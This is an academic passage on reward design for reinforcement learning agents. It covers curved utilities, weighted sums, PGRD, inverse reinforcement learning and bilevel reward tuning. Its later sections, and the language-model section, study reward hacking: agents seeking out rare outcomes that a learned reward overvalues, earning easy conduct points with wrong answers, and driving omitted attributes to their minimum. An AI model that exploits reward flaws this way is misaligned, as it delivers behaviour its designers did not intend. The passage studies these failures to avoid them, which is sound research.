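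*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two criteria can differ. Its example uses the sum of the logarithms of two totals as the utility, which ranks outcomes by the product of the totals. The reported values match three actions with totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9).

| Policy | Product in each run | Product of the average totals |
|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) or always (1, 9) | 9 | 9 |
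| Always (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 9 | 25 |

For a single run, (4, 4) is best. If only the long-run averages matter, alternating at random between the two extremes is better. No non-negative weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first.

The designer can also apply the curve at every time step and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues suggest this for car collisions, because many light bumps are not as bad as one serious crash. If harm grows with the square of the force, ten impacts of force 1 cause a total harm of 10, while one impact of force 10 causes 100. Squaring the total force would give 100 in both cases. Curving each step is also the easiest option to implement, since the designer can add the curved quantity to the attributes and give it its own weight.

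Curving the total for a whole run is harder, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. In an example from *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), a person can take €50 or gamble on getting €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they are already sure of €1,000. A square-root utility produces this pattern when the gamble has even odds. Starting from nothing, the expected utility is 7.07 for taking the €50 and 6.12 for gambling. Starting from €1,000, it is 32.40 for taking the €50 and 32.77 for gambling.

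Kim and colleagues handle rewards that curve in their attributes by letting the agent observe its running total of each attribute and giving it, at each step, a reward equal to the increase in utility since the previous step. These rewards add up to the utility of the final totals, so standard training methods apply. However, the agent has many more situations to learn about.

Some problems need more than one of these criteria. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who handle toxic substances, where a high dose can cause harm within a day, a month or several years. In their simulation, limiting exposure over different periods led to different work schedules. Stating only that harm is curved in dose therefore does not fully specify the utility.

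### Compromises that weighted sums cannot select

Suppose an agent can reach three combinations of speed and safety: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the reward is a weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the agent never chooses the compromise. If a designer who wants the compromise adjusts the weights, the agent's choice just jumps from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5.

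A utility equal to the worse of the two attributes gives the three options 0, 0 and 0.4, so it selects the compromise. The sum of the square roots also selects it, with 1.26 against 1 for each extreme. The result also depends on whether the utility is computed before or after averaging over runs. A coin flip between the extremes has average attributes of (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) if the utility is applied to the averages. If the utility is computed for each run and then averaged, the compromise is better, because the flip always leaves one attribute at zero.

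Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested several formulas on a continuous range of designs with two quantities to minimize, where lowering one raised the other. The range was curved so that the designs in the middle were worse than mixtures of the two at the ends. Minimizing the weighted sum gave one of the end designs at all 99 settings of the weights that Frommann tried. A formula based on the larger weighted quantity reached the designs in between. It also included a small multiple of the weighted sum to break ties, since otherwise lowering the smaller weighted quantity would bring no benefit.

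Weighted sums have no such problem when the range curves the other way. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), they are problematic mainly when the designer doesn't know the shape of the range in advance. This is common in training, because the designer usually learns what the agent can achieve only by training it.

### Balance and gambling

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between speed and safety, and each attribute equals the effort spent on it. With the reward √speed + √safety, an even split is best and earns 1.41, while putting everything into one attribute earns 1. With speed² + safety², putting everything into one attribute still earns 1, but an even split earns only 0.5, so an extreme is best. Concave rewards like the first favour balance because extra effort adds most to the reward when it goes to the attribute that has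 received least.

Weights also become easier to adjust. If safety has twice the weight of speed in the sum of square roots, the best split of effort is 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for safety. Small changes in the weights shift this split only slightly. In a plain weighted sum, all the effort goes to the attribute with the larger weight.

Curvature has a similar effect on risk. Suppose an agent can take x = 0.5 for certain or gamble, getting x = 1 if it succeeds and x = 0 if it fails. With a square-root reward, it should gamble only if the chance of success is above 71%. With a squared reward, a chance above 25% is enough. Lazzati and Metelli note that applying an increasing utility function to a single total doesn't change the best policy if nothing is random. With several attributes, the curves can affect the best policy even without randomness, as the split of effort shows.

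S-shaped curves combine both effects and can give unpleasant results. In the toxicity example, one utility is close to 1 when a worker's daily dose is well below 25 and close to 0 when it is well above. If two workers must share a total dose of 40, an even split gives a total utility of 1.85, while giving it all to one worker gives 1.00. If the total is 60, the even split gives only 0.15, while giving it all to one worker still gives 1.00. An optimiser would then give one person the whole dose, because further harm beyond the steep part of the curve barely lowers the utility.

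### Curved rewards for language models

Plain sums cause similar trouble in language-model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that added points for a correct answer to points for good conduct, such as basing claims on retrieved evidence. The conduct points were often easier to get, and the model could earn them even when its answer was wrong. In *C-MORAL* (2026), a language model had to redesign molecules while keeping their core structure. A similarity score fell from 0.58 to 0.35 after training on a plain average of rewards, and to 0.28 with a different training algorithm. Combining the rewards non-linearly brought the score back close to its original level.

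Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility that always rises with consumption but rises ever more slowly, with a slope that is infinite at zero and approaches zero as consumption grows. Their transformation of a reward r is

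- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if r is above the threshold τ, or ln(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

Here γ sets how quickly further gains lose value, and β sets the penalty for falling below the threshold. The slope below the threshold is constant, so the transformation only loosely follows the condition of an infinite slope at zero.

In the 2026 workshop version, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, then added it to the helpfulness reward. After searching over a few settings, they chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1. With these settings, an answer with helpfulness 4 and harmlessness −3 gets 4 − 6 = −2, while an answer with helpfulness 0 and harmlessness 1 gets about 0.69. Without the transformation, both answers would get 1.

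A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the results with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties. The transformed reward won 75% of the rest, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner. The table counts ties as half a win, so 0.5 means no difference from the plain sum.

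| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Double slope below 0, logarithm above | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Double slope below 0 only | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The extra penalty for harmful answers seems to account for much of the benefit. With the penalty alone, the model did better on both measures than with the plain sum. Adding the logarithm made the model more harmless but somewhat less helpful. The logarithm alone led the model to dodge questions, which is surprising because the logarithm reduces the reward for being more harmless than necessary.

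The plain sum used equal weights with no tuning, while the transformation's settings came from a search. A weighted sum that put more weight on harmlessness would have been a fairer comparison and might have achieved part of the gain. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are no larger than expected from sampling 2,000 test prompts alone, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

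Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, because reward models fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero point. A harmlessness score of 0 does not necessarily mark the boundary of acceptable behaviour, and a designer who replaces the reward model has to choose the threshold again.

### Curved utilities as changing linear rewards

When a utility is curved in average attributes, the value of one output depends on all the others. A first safe answer may be worth more than another safe answer from a model that is already safe. Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, study models that generate images and molecules, and consider utilities of the form

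F = E[r(x)] − Ψ(m), where m = E[φ(x)]

Here r is an ordinary reward, φ(x) lists the attributes of output x, m is their average over the model's outputs, and Ψ is a convex cost. If the model produces x slightly more often and y slightly less often, F changes in proportion to g(x) − g(y), where

g(x) = r(x) − ∇Ψ(m) · φ(x)

For small changes, the curved utility acts like a reward that is linear in the attributes. Its weights are the utility's slopes at the current attribute averages, so they change as the model changes.

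If the utility is √m₁ + √m₂, the weight on each attribute is 1/(2√m), where m is that attribute's average. Averages of 0.81 and 0.09 therefore give weights of 0.56 and 1.67. The attribute with the lower average gets three times the weight, and its weight falls as its average rises. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar without starting from a utility. They raise the weights of attributes that lag, fluctuate or stop improving, and report better balance and performance than with fixed weights.

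The final weights alone may not reproduce the best behaviour. If the only possible outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the utility √m₁ + √m₂ is highest when the model produces each half the time. Both weights are then 0.71, so both outputs have the same reward, and a model that always produces (1, 0) gets the same average reward as one that produces each half the time. Bobrin and colleagues avoid this by also penalising departures from the original model. With the most common penalty, the best new probability of each output is its old probability times exp(g(x)/α), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where α is the strength of the penalty.

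The method finds the weights without repeated retraining by using the tangents of a concave curve, which never fall below it. For instance, √m is the smallest value of zm + 1/(4z) over all positive z, and the z that achieves it is the slope 1/(2√m). Searching for the best slopes on a stored set of outputs is a convex problem with one unknown per attribute and one more to make the probabilities sum to 1. The model then trains once, with each stored output weighted by how much more or less common it should become. The proof that this finds the best distribution requires a concave utility and some technical conditions, and doesn't cover errors from a limited set of stored outputs.

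In one molecule experiment, the method took about an hour, compared with 12 to 35 hours for earlier methods. Its effect on the utility was less clear. In another experiment, which aimed to raise the average reward of the best 10% of molecules, that average was 94.9 before training and 95.0 after it, while a slower method reached 97.9. These experiments used averages over the best outputs, not utilities of average attributes, so they test the general approach more than the formula for g. The method also can't teach a model to produce outputs that the original model never produces, however high their reward.

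## Choosing weights by the behaviour they produce

The fitting methods described so far compare the reward with a target or a preference for each case. A designer can instead judge the weights by the expected utility of what an agent does after optimising the reward. A reward that misses every individual target is then good enough if the agent behaves well.

Suppose an agent can choose behaviour A, which is fast but unsafe, or behaviour B, which is safe but slow. The reward for A is the speed weight w₁ and the reward for B is the safety weight w₂, so an agent that maximises reward chooses the behaviour with the larger weight. The designer gets a utility of 0.2 from A and 0.5 from B. Setting w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.5 makes the rewards equal these utilities, but weights of 7 and 7.01 also make the agent choose B and give the designer the same utility of 0.5.

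Gradient methods can't use this utility directly. As the safety weight rises, the utility stays at 0.2, jumps to 0.5 when w₂ passes w₁, and stays there. At weights of 0.7 and 0.2 the agent makes the wrong choice, but small changes to the weights don't alter that choice, so the slope is zero.

The slope returns if the agent chooses B with probability σ(β(w₂ − w₁)), where β sets how reliably it picks the higher reward. The designer's expected utility is then

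U(w) = 0.2 + 0.3σ(β(w₂ − w₁))

At weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the slope with respect to w₂ is about 0.07 for β = 1 and 0.02 for β = 10, but less than 10⁻²⁰ for β = 100. As with the smoothed threshold in an earlier section, a larger β brings the problem closer to the original but makes it harder to search. The slope always has the right sign, so a gradient method keeps raising the safety weight relative to the speed weight. It never reaches a maximum, because U only approaches 0.5 as the gap between the weights grows. Some agents do choose at random in this way, and the formula is exact for them.

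### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, began a line of work on what later papers call the optimal reward problem. The designer looks for

w* = the weights w that maximise U(w)

where U(w) is the designer's expected utility when the agent acts on the reward r(·; w). The obvious solution is to give the agent the designer's own utility as its reward. No other reward can do better if the agent maximises perfectly, but real agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward can make up for some of them.

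An agent that plans three steps ahead and gets a reward only for eating has no reason to prefer one direction when the nearest food is five steps away, because every plan it can consider earns 0. A small bonus for places it hasn't visited recently would keep it moving until the food came within range, so it would eat more, even though the designer doesn't value the visits themselves.

This goes further than reward shaping, which adds terms to a reward to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The best reward for a limited agent may lead to behaviour that an unlimited agent would avoid, so it can become a bad reward when the agent improves. An agent that could plan six steps ahead would find the food without help, and a large enough bonus might keep it moving around the area instead of eating.

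### PGRD step by step

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), by the same three researchers, introduces an algorithm called Policy Gradient for Reward Design, or PGRD. The agent's planner turns the reward into behaviour, so the weights of the reward are also the parameters of the agent's policy. PGRD adjusts them while the agent acts, repeating five steps:

1. The agent scores each action a by looking d steps ahead with its model of the environment. The score is Q_d(o, a) = r(o, a; w) + γ Σ T(o′|o, a) · max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b). Here o is what the agent observes now, T is the model's probability of observing o′ next, γ discounts later rewards, and Q₀ is the reward itself.
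2. It picks an action with probability μ(a), which is proportional to exp(βQ(a)).
3. It acts, and the designer's own reward u for the result arrives.
4. PGRD calculates how the weights influenced the choice, β(∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)), and adds this to a fading record z of earlier influences.
5. It changes the weights by α(u · z − λw), where α is the step size and λ a small penalty on large weights.

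Step 4 requires ∇Q, the effect of the weights on a score. When the reward is a weighted sum, ∇Q(a) is the discounted total of attributes that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The agent can compute it during the same look-ahead. The PGRD paper takes this result from *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012), which first appeared in 2007. That paper's version of the formula in step 4 includes the factors μ(b), which are missing from the formula printed in the PGRD paper.

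With agents A and B there is nothing to plan, so each score is just a weight. If the speed weight starts at 0.6 and the safety weight at 0.4, with β = 5, α = 0.1 and no penalty, the agent chooses B 27% of the time. When it does, the designer gets 0.5 and the weights move to about 0.42 for speed and 0.58 for safety. When it chooses A, the designer still gets 0.2, and the weights move slightly the wrong way, to 0.63 and 0.37. On average, the safety weight rises by 0.03 and the speed weight falls by 0.03, the same change a gradient step on U would make.

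Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a stable point, typically near a local maximum of the designer's return. The proof assumes that the agent's model is fixed and that the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. It also requires a penalty above zero and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The experiments used no penalty and a constant step size, so they test the algorithm outside the theorem's conditions.

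### What PGRD achieved

In three of the four experiments, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. A worm was never more than six steps away, so a bird that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from a new reward. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead ate significantly more when PGRD adapted their reward than when they kept the designer's.

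The form of the reward also affected the results. When the reward had a separate weight for every combination of location, worm position and action (135 in all), birds of every planning depth approached the best possible result. A more compact reward depended on how long ago the bird had last visited a place or taken an action there. Birds that planned three to five steps ahead learned faster with this reward, but birds that planned less never reached the best result.

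Another experiment gave the birds a false model with no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest, but all of them eventually did as well as possible. A theorem in the paper explains why a reward can make up for a false model. For any scores C(o, a) that would produce good behaviour, the reward

r(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′|o, a) · max_b C(o′, b)

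leads a planner with model T to exactly those scores. But such a reward contains a correction for every error in the model. It says little about what the designer values, and giving it to an agent with a correct model could produce strange behaviour.

The last experiment used a two-jointed robot arm that had to swing its tip above a set height. The agent controlling the arm had a perfect model but could not plan far enough ahead to find the best action. Adapting 13 weights improved its results, and planning six steps ahead worked better than not planning.

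Sorg and colleagues chose the best step size and rate of fading for each planning depth, so applying PGRD to a new task will probably require some tuning. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) adds that PGRD works only for agents that plan by looking ahead. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning today don't plan this way, and adjusting a reward for them means following its effect through training.

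### Weights inferred from demonstrations

A designer who can't state utilities may still be able to show good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available, or close to it.

Write m(π) for the expected attributes of policy π. If the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected reward is w · m(π), and the best achievable value is

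V(w) = max_π w · m(π)

For a fixed policy, w · m(π) is linear in the weights, so V is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Let π* be the best policy for w. If the weights change to v, the agent can still follow π*, so

V(v) ≥ v · m(π*) = V(w) + (v − w) · m(π*)

This makes m(π*), the attributes that the best policy is expected to produce, a subgradient of V. A subgradient is a slope that is also defined at kinks. For agents A and B, V is the larger of w₁ and w₂. Its subgradient is (1, 0) where A is best and (0, 1) where B is best. At a tie, any weighted average of the two is a subgradient.

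A natural loss is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the fitted reward, V(w) − w · m_E, where m_E is the demonstrator's average attributes. It is convex because V is convex and the subtracted term is linear. If the demonstrator always behaves like B, the loss is w₁ − w₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is also 0 when both weights are 0, because every policy is equally good under a reward that is always zero. The designer needs another requirement to exclude such useless answers.

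Neu and Szepesvári avoid the problem by comparing policies. For each set of weights, they compute the scores of the best plan, turn them into choice probabilities as PGRD does, and take the squared difference from the demonstrator's choices. This loss isn't convex. For a demonstrator who always chooses B, with β = 1, it is 2σ(w₁ − w₂)², which is about 2.0 when w₁ − w₂ is 8 and 0.5 when it is 0. A convex loss would be at most the average of these, 1.25, when the difference is 4, but this loss is 1.93.

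The experiments tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid, with five attributes and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. The table gives the average error in the recovered policy. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, and RPROP adapts the step size for each weight. The "max margin" method searches for a policy whose expected attributes match the demonstrator's.

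| Attributes | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed by a linear transformation | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With random noise added | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The measure favours the gradient methods, since max margin doesn't try to copy individual choices. But Neu and Szepesvári also show that matching attributes guarantees good performance only if the attributes are scaled correctly. In their second task, sailing a boat, one of the six attributes has a true weight of −100,000, so an error of 0.01 in its expected value would change the reward by 1,000.

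The method's main drawback is that each update requires solving the planning problem again. Small changes in the weights usually change the solution only slightly, so Neu and Szepesvári suggest updating the plan and the weights in parallel.

### Smoothing the planner

The scores in this method have kinks where the best plan changes. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove them by replacing the maximum in each planning step with a smooth function such as

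(1/k) log Σ exp(kQ)

For scores of 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1.05 with k = 1 and 0.505 with k = 10, compared with a true maximum of 0.5. Repeating the planning calculation for the slopes then gives the gradient of every score. A follow-up, *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017), updates the reward after each observed action, without waiting for a full set of demonstrations.

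Li and colleagues fit the weights by making the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. They state that the loss is convex when the reward is linear and planning is exact, and that a large k brings the smoothed loss close to convex. A small example shows that neither holds in general. A robot can stay outside a room or go in, and inside it can take a parcel, which earns w, or leave it, which earns nothing. The demonstrator goes in and takes the parcel. With exact planning, going in has a score of max(w, 0), and the loss with β = 1 is

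log(1 + exp(−max(w, 0))) + log(1 + exp(−w))

The loss is 2.01 at w = −1 and 0.63 at w = 1, so if it were convex it would be at most 1.32 at w = 0. It is 1.39 there, so it is not convex. With k = 1, the score of going in becomes log(1 + eʷ), and the loss simplifies to log(2 + eʷ) − w, which is convex. The large k therefore makes the loss non-convex here. Li and colleagues also run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, which is sensible for any non-convex loss.

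### Maximum-entropy fitting

In the parcel example, the robot has three possible courses of behaviour, which earn 0, 0 and w. The loss is convex because it equals minus the logarithm of eʷ/(2 + eʷ), the probability that the robot picks the demonstrated course if it chooses among the three with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their rewards.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses this model in general. Many distributions over courses of behaviour have the same average attributes as the demonstrations, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. The probability of a course τ with total attributes x(τ) is then proportional to exp(w · x(τ)), and the loss is

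L(w) = log Σ exp(w · x(τ)) − w · m_E

This is the Plackett-Luce loss for a single pick from a list of every possible course of behaviour. Its gradient is the model's expected attributes minus the demonstrator's, so the two match at the minimum. If the demonstrator behaves like B in 70% of cases, the best safety weight is 0.85 above the speed weight. If the demonstrator always behaves like B, the gap between the weights grows without limit, as it did for consistent comparisons.

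According to *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loss is convex whenever the total reward of a course is linear in the weights. This guarantee doesn't apply to neural rewards or to the rewards the paper studies, which depend on the distance between a state's attributes and the weights. The same gap in expected attributes is still useful for training neural rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that passes it back through a network as the error signal.

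With four actions available at each of 20 steps, the sum in the loss covers about a trillion courses of action. A planner can compute the sum step by step if it has a model of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that without one, the designer must use samples or learn a model first.

### When outcomes are partly luck

If actions have random results, the demonstrator doesn't choose the whole course of behaviour, and a good outcome may be luck. A later version of the method, maximum causal entropy, therefore measures only the randomness in the agent's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two losses for it. The min-max loss is

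max_π [w · m(π) + βH(π)] − w · m_E

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choices and β, in this formula, is the weight on it. This is again a maximum of linear functions minus a linear one, so it is convex with or without luck. The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated actions. The two agree, apart from the factor β, if actions have certain results. Otherwise the likelihood loss contains an extra term for how much better the next states turned out than the agent could have expected. This averages to zero over unlimited demonstrations but not over a few, and it can make the loss non-convex.

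Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a two-step example. In the first step, one action always leads to state Y, and the other leads to X or Y with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can collect or decline a reward worth w₁ in X and w₂ in Y. In the only demonstration, the agent takes the gamble, reaches Y and collects the reward. The table gives their values for the likelihood loss, along with the min-max loss calculated for the same demonstration.

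| Weights w₁ and w₂ | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| −1 and 3 (halfway) | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| −4 and 2 | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The likelihood loss is higher halfway than at either end, so a gradient method could settle on the wrong side of the ridge.

For rewards that are weighted sums of attributes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the min-max weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The result requires that n is large enough and that every change to the weights affects behaviour. It holds even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly; the fit then approaches the closest available match. They report no experiments.

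No number of demonstrations can fully determine the reward. Suppose each state has a number h, and every step's reward rises by the current state's h and falls by the expected h of the next state. The changes cancel from one step to the next, so the agent behaves as before. A reward recovered from demonstrations can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly without matching the designer's utility at each step. If the same actions led to different states in a new environment, the changes would no longer cancel, and the agent might behave badly.

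*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) formulates the search for a reward as a convex program that a general-purpose solver can solve. It recommends this over maximum-entropy fitting when results must be reproducible or computing time is limited.

### Following the reward through training

The optimal reward problem is harder for an agent that has to be trained, because the weights affect the designer's utility only through the trained policy. Researchers call this a bilevel problem. The inner level trains the agent on the reward, and the outer level adjusts the reward to improve the designer's utility.

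For agents A and B, let p be the probability of choosing B, and let the inner level maximise the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

w₁(1 − p) + w₂p + H(p)/β

The best p is σ(β(w₂ − w₁)), the softened choice from the start of this section. An entropy bonus, which is common in training, thus gives the outer level a usable slope. In general, let G be the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to the policy's parameters θ, and let C hold its mixed derivatives with respect to θ and the weights. The effect of the weights on the trained policy is then

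dθ*/dw = −G⁻¹C

This is a single division when the policy has one parameter, but with a million parameters G has a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies the case in which neither level is convex and several policies may be best for the same reward. In that case, even an exact gradient would guarantee no more than it does for a neural reward model.

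Meta-gradient methods avoid the matrix by differentiating through only one or a few updates. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one update to tune a coefficient in the agent's loss, and the same calculation works for reward weights. The update changes θ to θ̃ = θ − η∇L(θ; w), where L is the agent's loss and η is the step size. The chain rule then gives the effect of w on the designer's utility at θ̃.

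The result depends on what the agent already does. Suppose the two weights are equal, η = 1, and θ is the log-odds of choosing B. If the agent chooses B half the time, the slope of the designer's utility with respect to w₂ is about 0.019. If it chooses B only 1% of the time, the slope is about 0.00003. Looking ahead by one update also misses the value of a reward whose benefits appear late in training, such as a bonus for exploring.

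Changing the reward during training can work very well in simple cases. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves this for a designer who already knows the best policy and an agent that picks at random among the actions with the highest reward. In each round, the designer gives the lowest reward to the worst action the agent still takes. If the actions are to behave like A, B, C or D, the agent drops D, then A, then B, leaving only C, and the designer's average utility rises from 0.425 to 0.57, then 0.75, then 1. The number of rounds never exceeds the number of actions.

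A reward written as a computer program may have no adjustable numbers to differentiate with respect to. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to write such programs. Each outer step samples several programs and trains an agent on each. It then makes the model more likely to write the programs whose agents performed better, without differentiating through the agents' training.

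Sampling also smooths the jump between A and B, even for an agent that always picks the higher reward. If the designer draws the gap w₂ − w₁ from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the agent chooses B in 16% of draws. That share rises smoothly with the mean, so the expected utility has a slope. But every draw requires a complete training run. With eight draws per step, all eight agents choose A in 25% of steps, and those steps give no information about which way to move the weights.

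## Why a close fit can still produce bad behaviour

Training an agent for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, so most designers judge a reward by its average error on a set of cases. A low error doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agent may seek out cases that were rare in the data, or the reward may omit an attribute that matters. The targets may also already include future benefits, which the agent can then collect repeatedly.

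### Rare cases that the agent seeks out

Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes. An ordinary outcome has utility 0.5 and makes up 98.9% of the designer's data. A good one has utility 0.9 and makes up 1%, and a disastrous one has utility 0 and makes up 0.1%. The fitted reward equals the utility of the first two outcomes but gives the disaster a reward of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001. An agent that maximises this reward always picks the disaster, and its regret, the utility it loses compared with the best available policy, is 0.9.

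A small enough error does rule this out. If the agent picks outcome c when b is the best, then r(c) must be at least r(b), so

U(b) − U(c) ≤ |U(b) − r(b)| + |r(c) − U(c)|

The regret is therefore at most the sum of two errors. If every outcome makes up at least a share p of the data and the mean squared error is ε, this sum is at most √(2ε/p). To guarantee a regret below 0.1 when p = 0.001, the mean squared error must be below 0.000005, 200 times smaller than in the example. A language model can write so many different answers that most of them make up far less than 0.001 of the data, so the required error is too small to reach in practice.

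In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps. They prove that for a given data distribution that covers every possible step, a low enough expected error on test cases guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function with that error can still lead to high regret. Testing on held-out cases doesn't help if they come from the same distribution as the training data.

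Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each outcome's original probability by exp(r/α), where α is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies this to an agent that originally produces the three outcomes as often as they occur in the data.

| Penalty strength α | Chance of disaster | Average reward | Average utility |
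|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.07 | 24% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 42% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.99 | 0.06 |

A moderate penalty lets the agent benefit from an imperfect reward. As the penalty weakens, utility rises and then collapses, but the average reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop weakening the penalty.

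The penalty works by preventing any outcome from becoming more than exp(R/α) times as common, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Here R is 0.5, so the limit is 148 times at α = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at α = 0.05. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a more general bound. For outputs that are at most C times as common under the trained policy as in the training data, the error can grow by at most a factor of C. The bound doesn't limit the error this way for the remaining outputs, so their total share has to be small.

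*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret of agents with a similar penalty by a multiple of the error in their estimated values. The multiple grows as the penalty weakens, as the data cover the best policy less well, and as the agent gives more weight to later rewards. For instance, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the multiple ten times as large if nothing else changes. Fluri and colleagues also show that high regret remains possible with a penalty.

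Averaging causes a similar problem even when the agent trains on a perfect reward. Suppose two goals lead to the same behaviour in 99.9% of training environments, and each environment is worth at most 1. An agent that learned the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may produce such an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this result. It also proves that an agent avoids the wrong goal if training brings its largest expected regret close to the minimum, since rare environments then count as much as common ones.

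A designer can apply the same idea to uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a cautious policy has utility 0.3 under both of two plausible rewards, while a bolder one has 0.9 under the first and 0.25 under the second. Maximising the worst-case utility selects the cautious policy, even though it falls 0.6 short of the bolder one under the first reward. Minimising the worst-case regret selects the bolder policy, which falls at most 0.05 short of the cautious one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for minimising worst-case regret and reports that maximising worst-case utility was consistently too pessimistic in its experiments.

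### Attributes that the reward omits

More varied data can reveal that a reward is wrong about a rare outcome, but it may not help if the reward lacks a relevant attribute. The omission may also go unnoticed. For instance, if every agent in the data is equally safe, a reward based on speed alone may match all the targets exactly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an agent optimises such a reward. Their model makes these assumptions:

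- The designer's utility rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the agent reaches the limit, it can raise one only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The reward rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The agent keeps changing the world until the reward approaches its highest possible value.

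"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the agent settles in one state, every attribute omitted from its reward function is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward function includes.

A system that recommends online content illustrates the model. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is their sum. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about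 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which reduces utility to 14.1.

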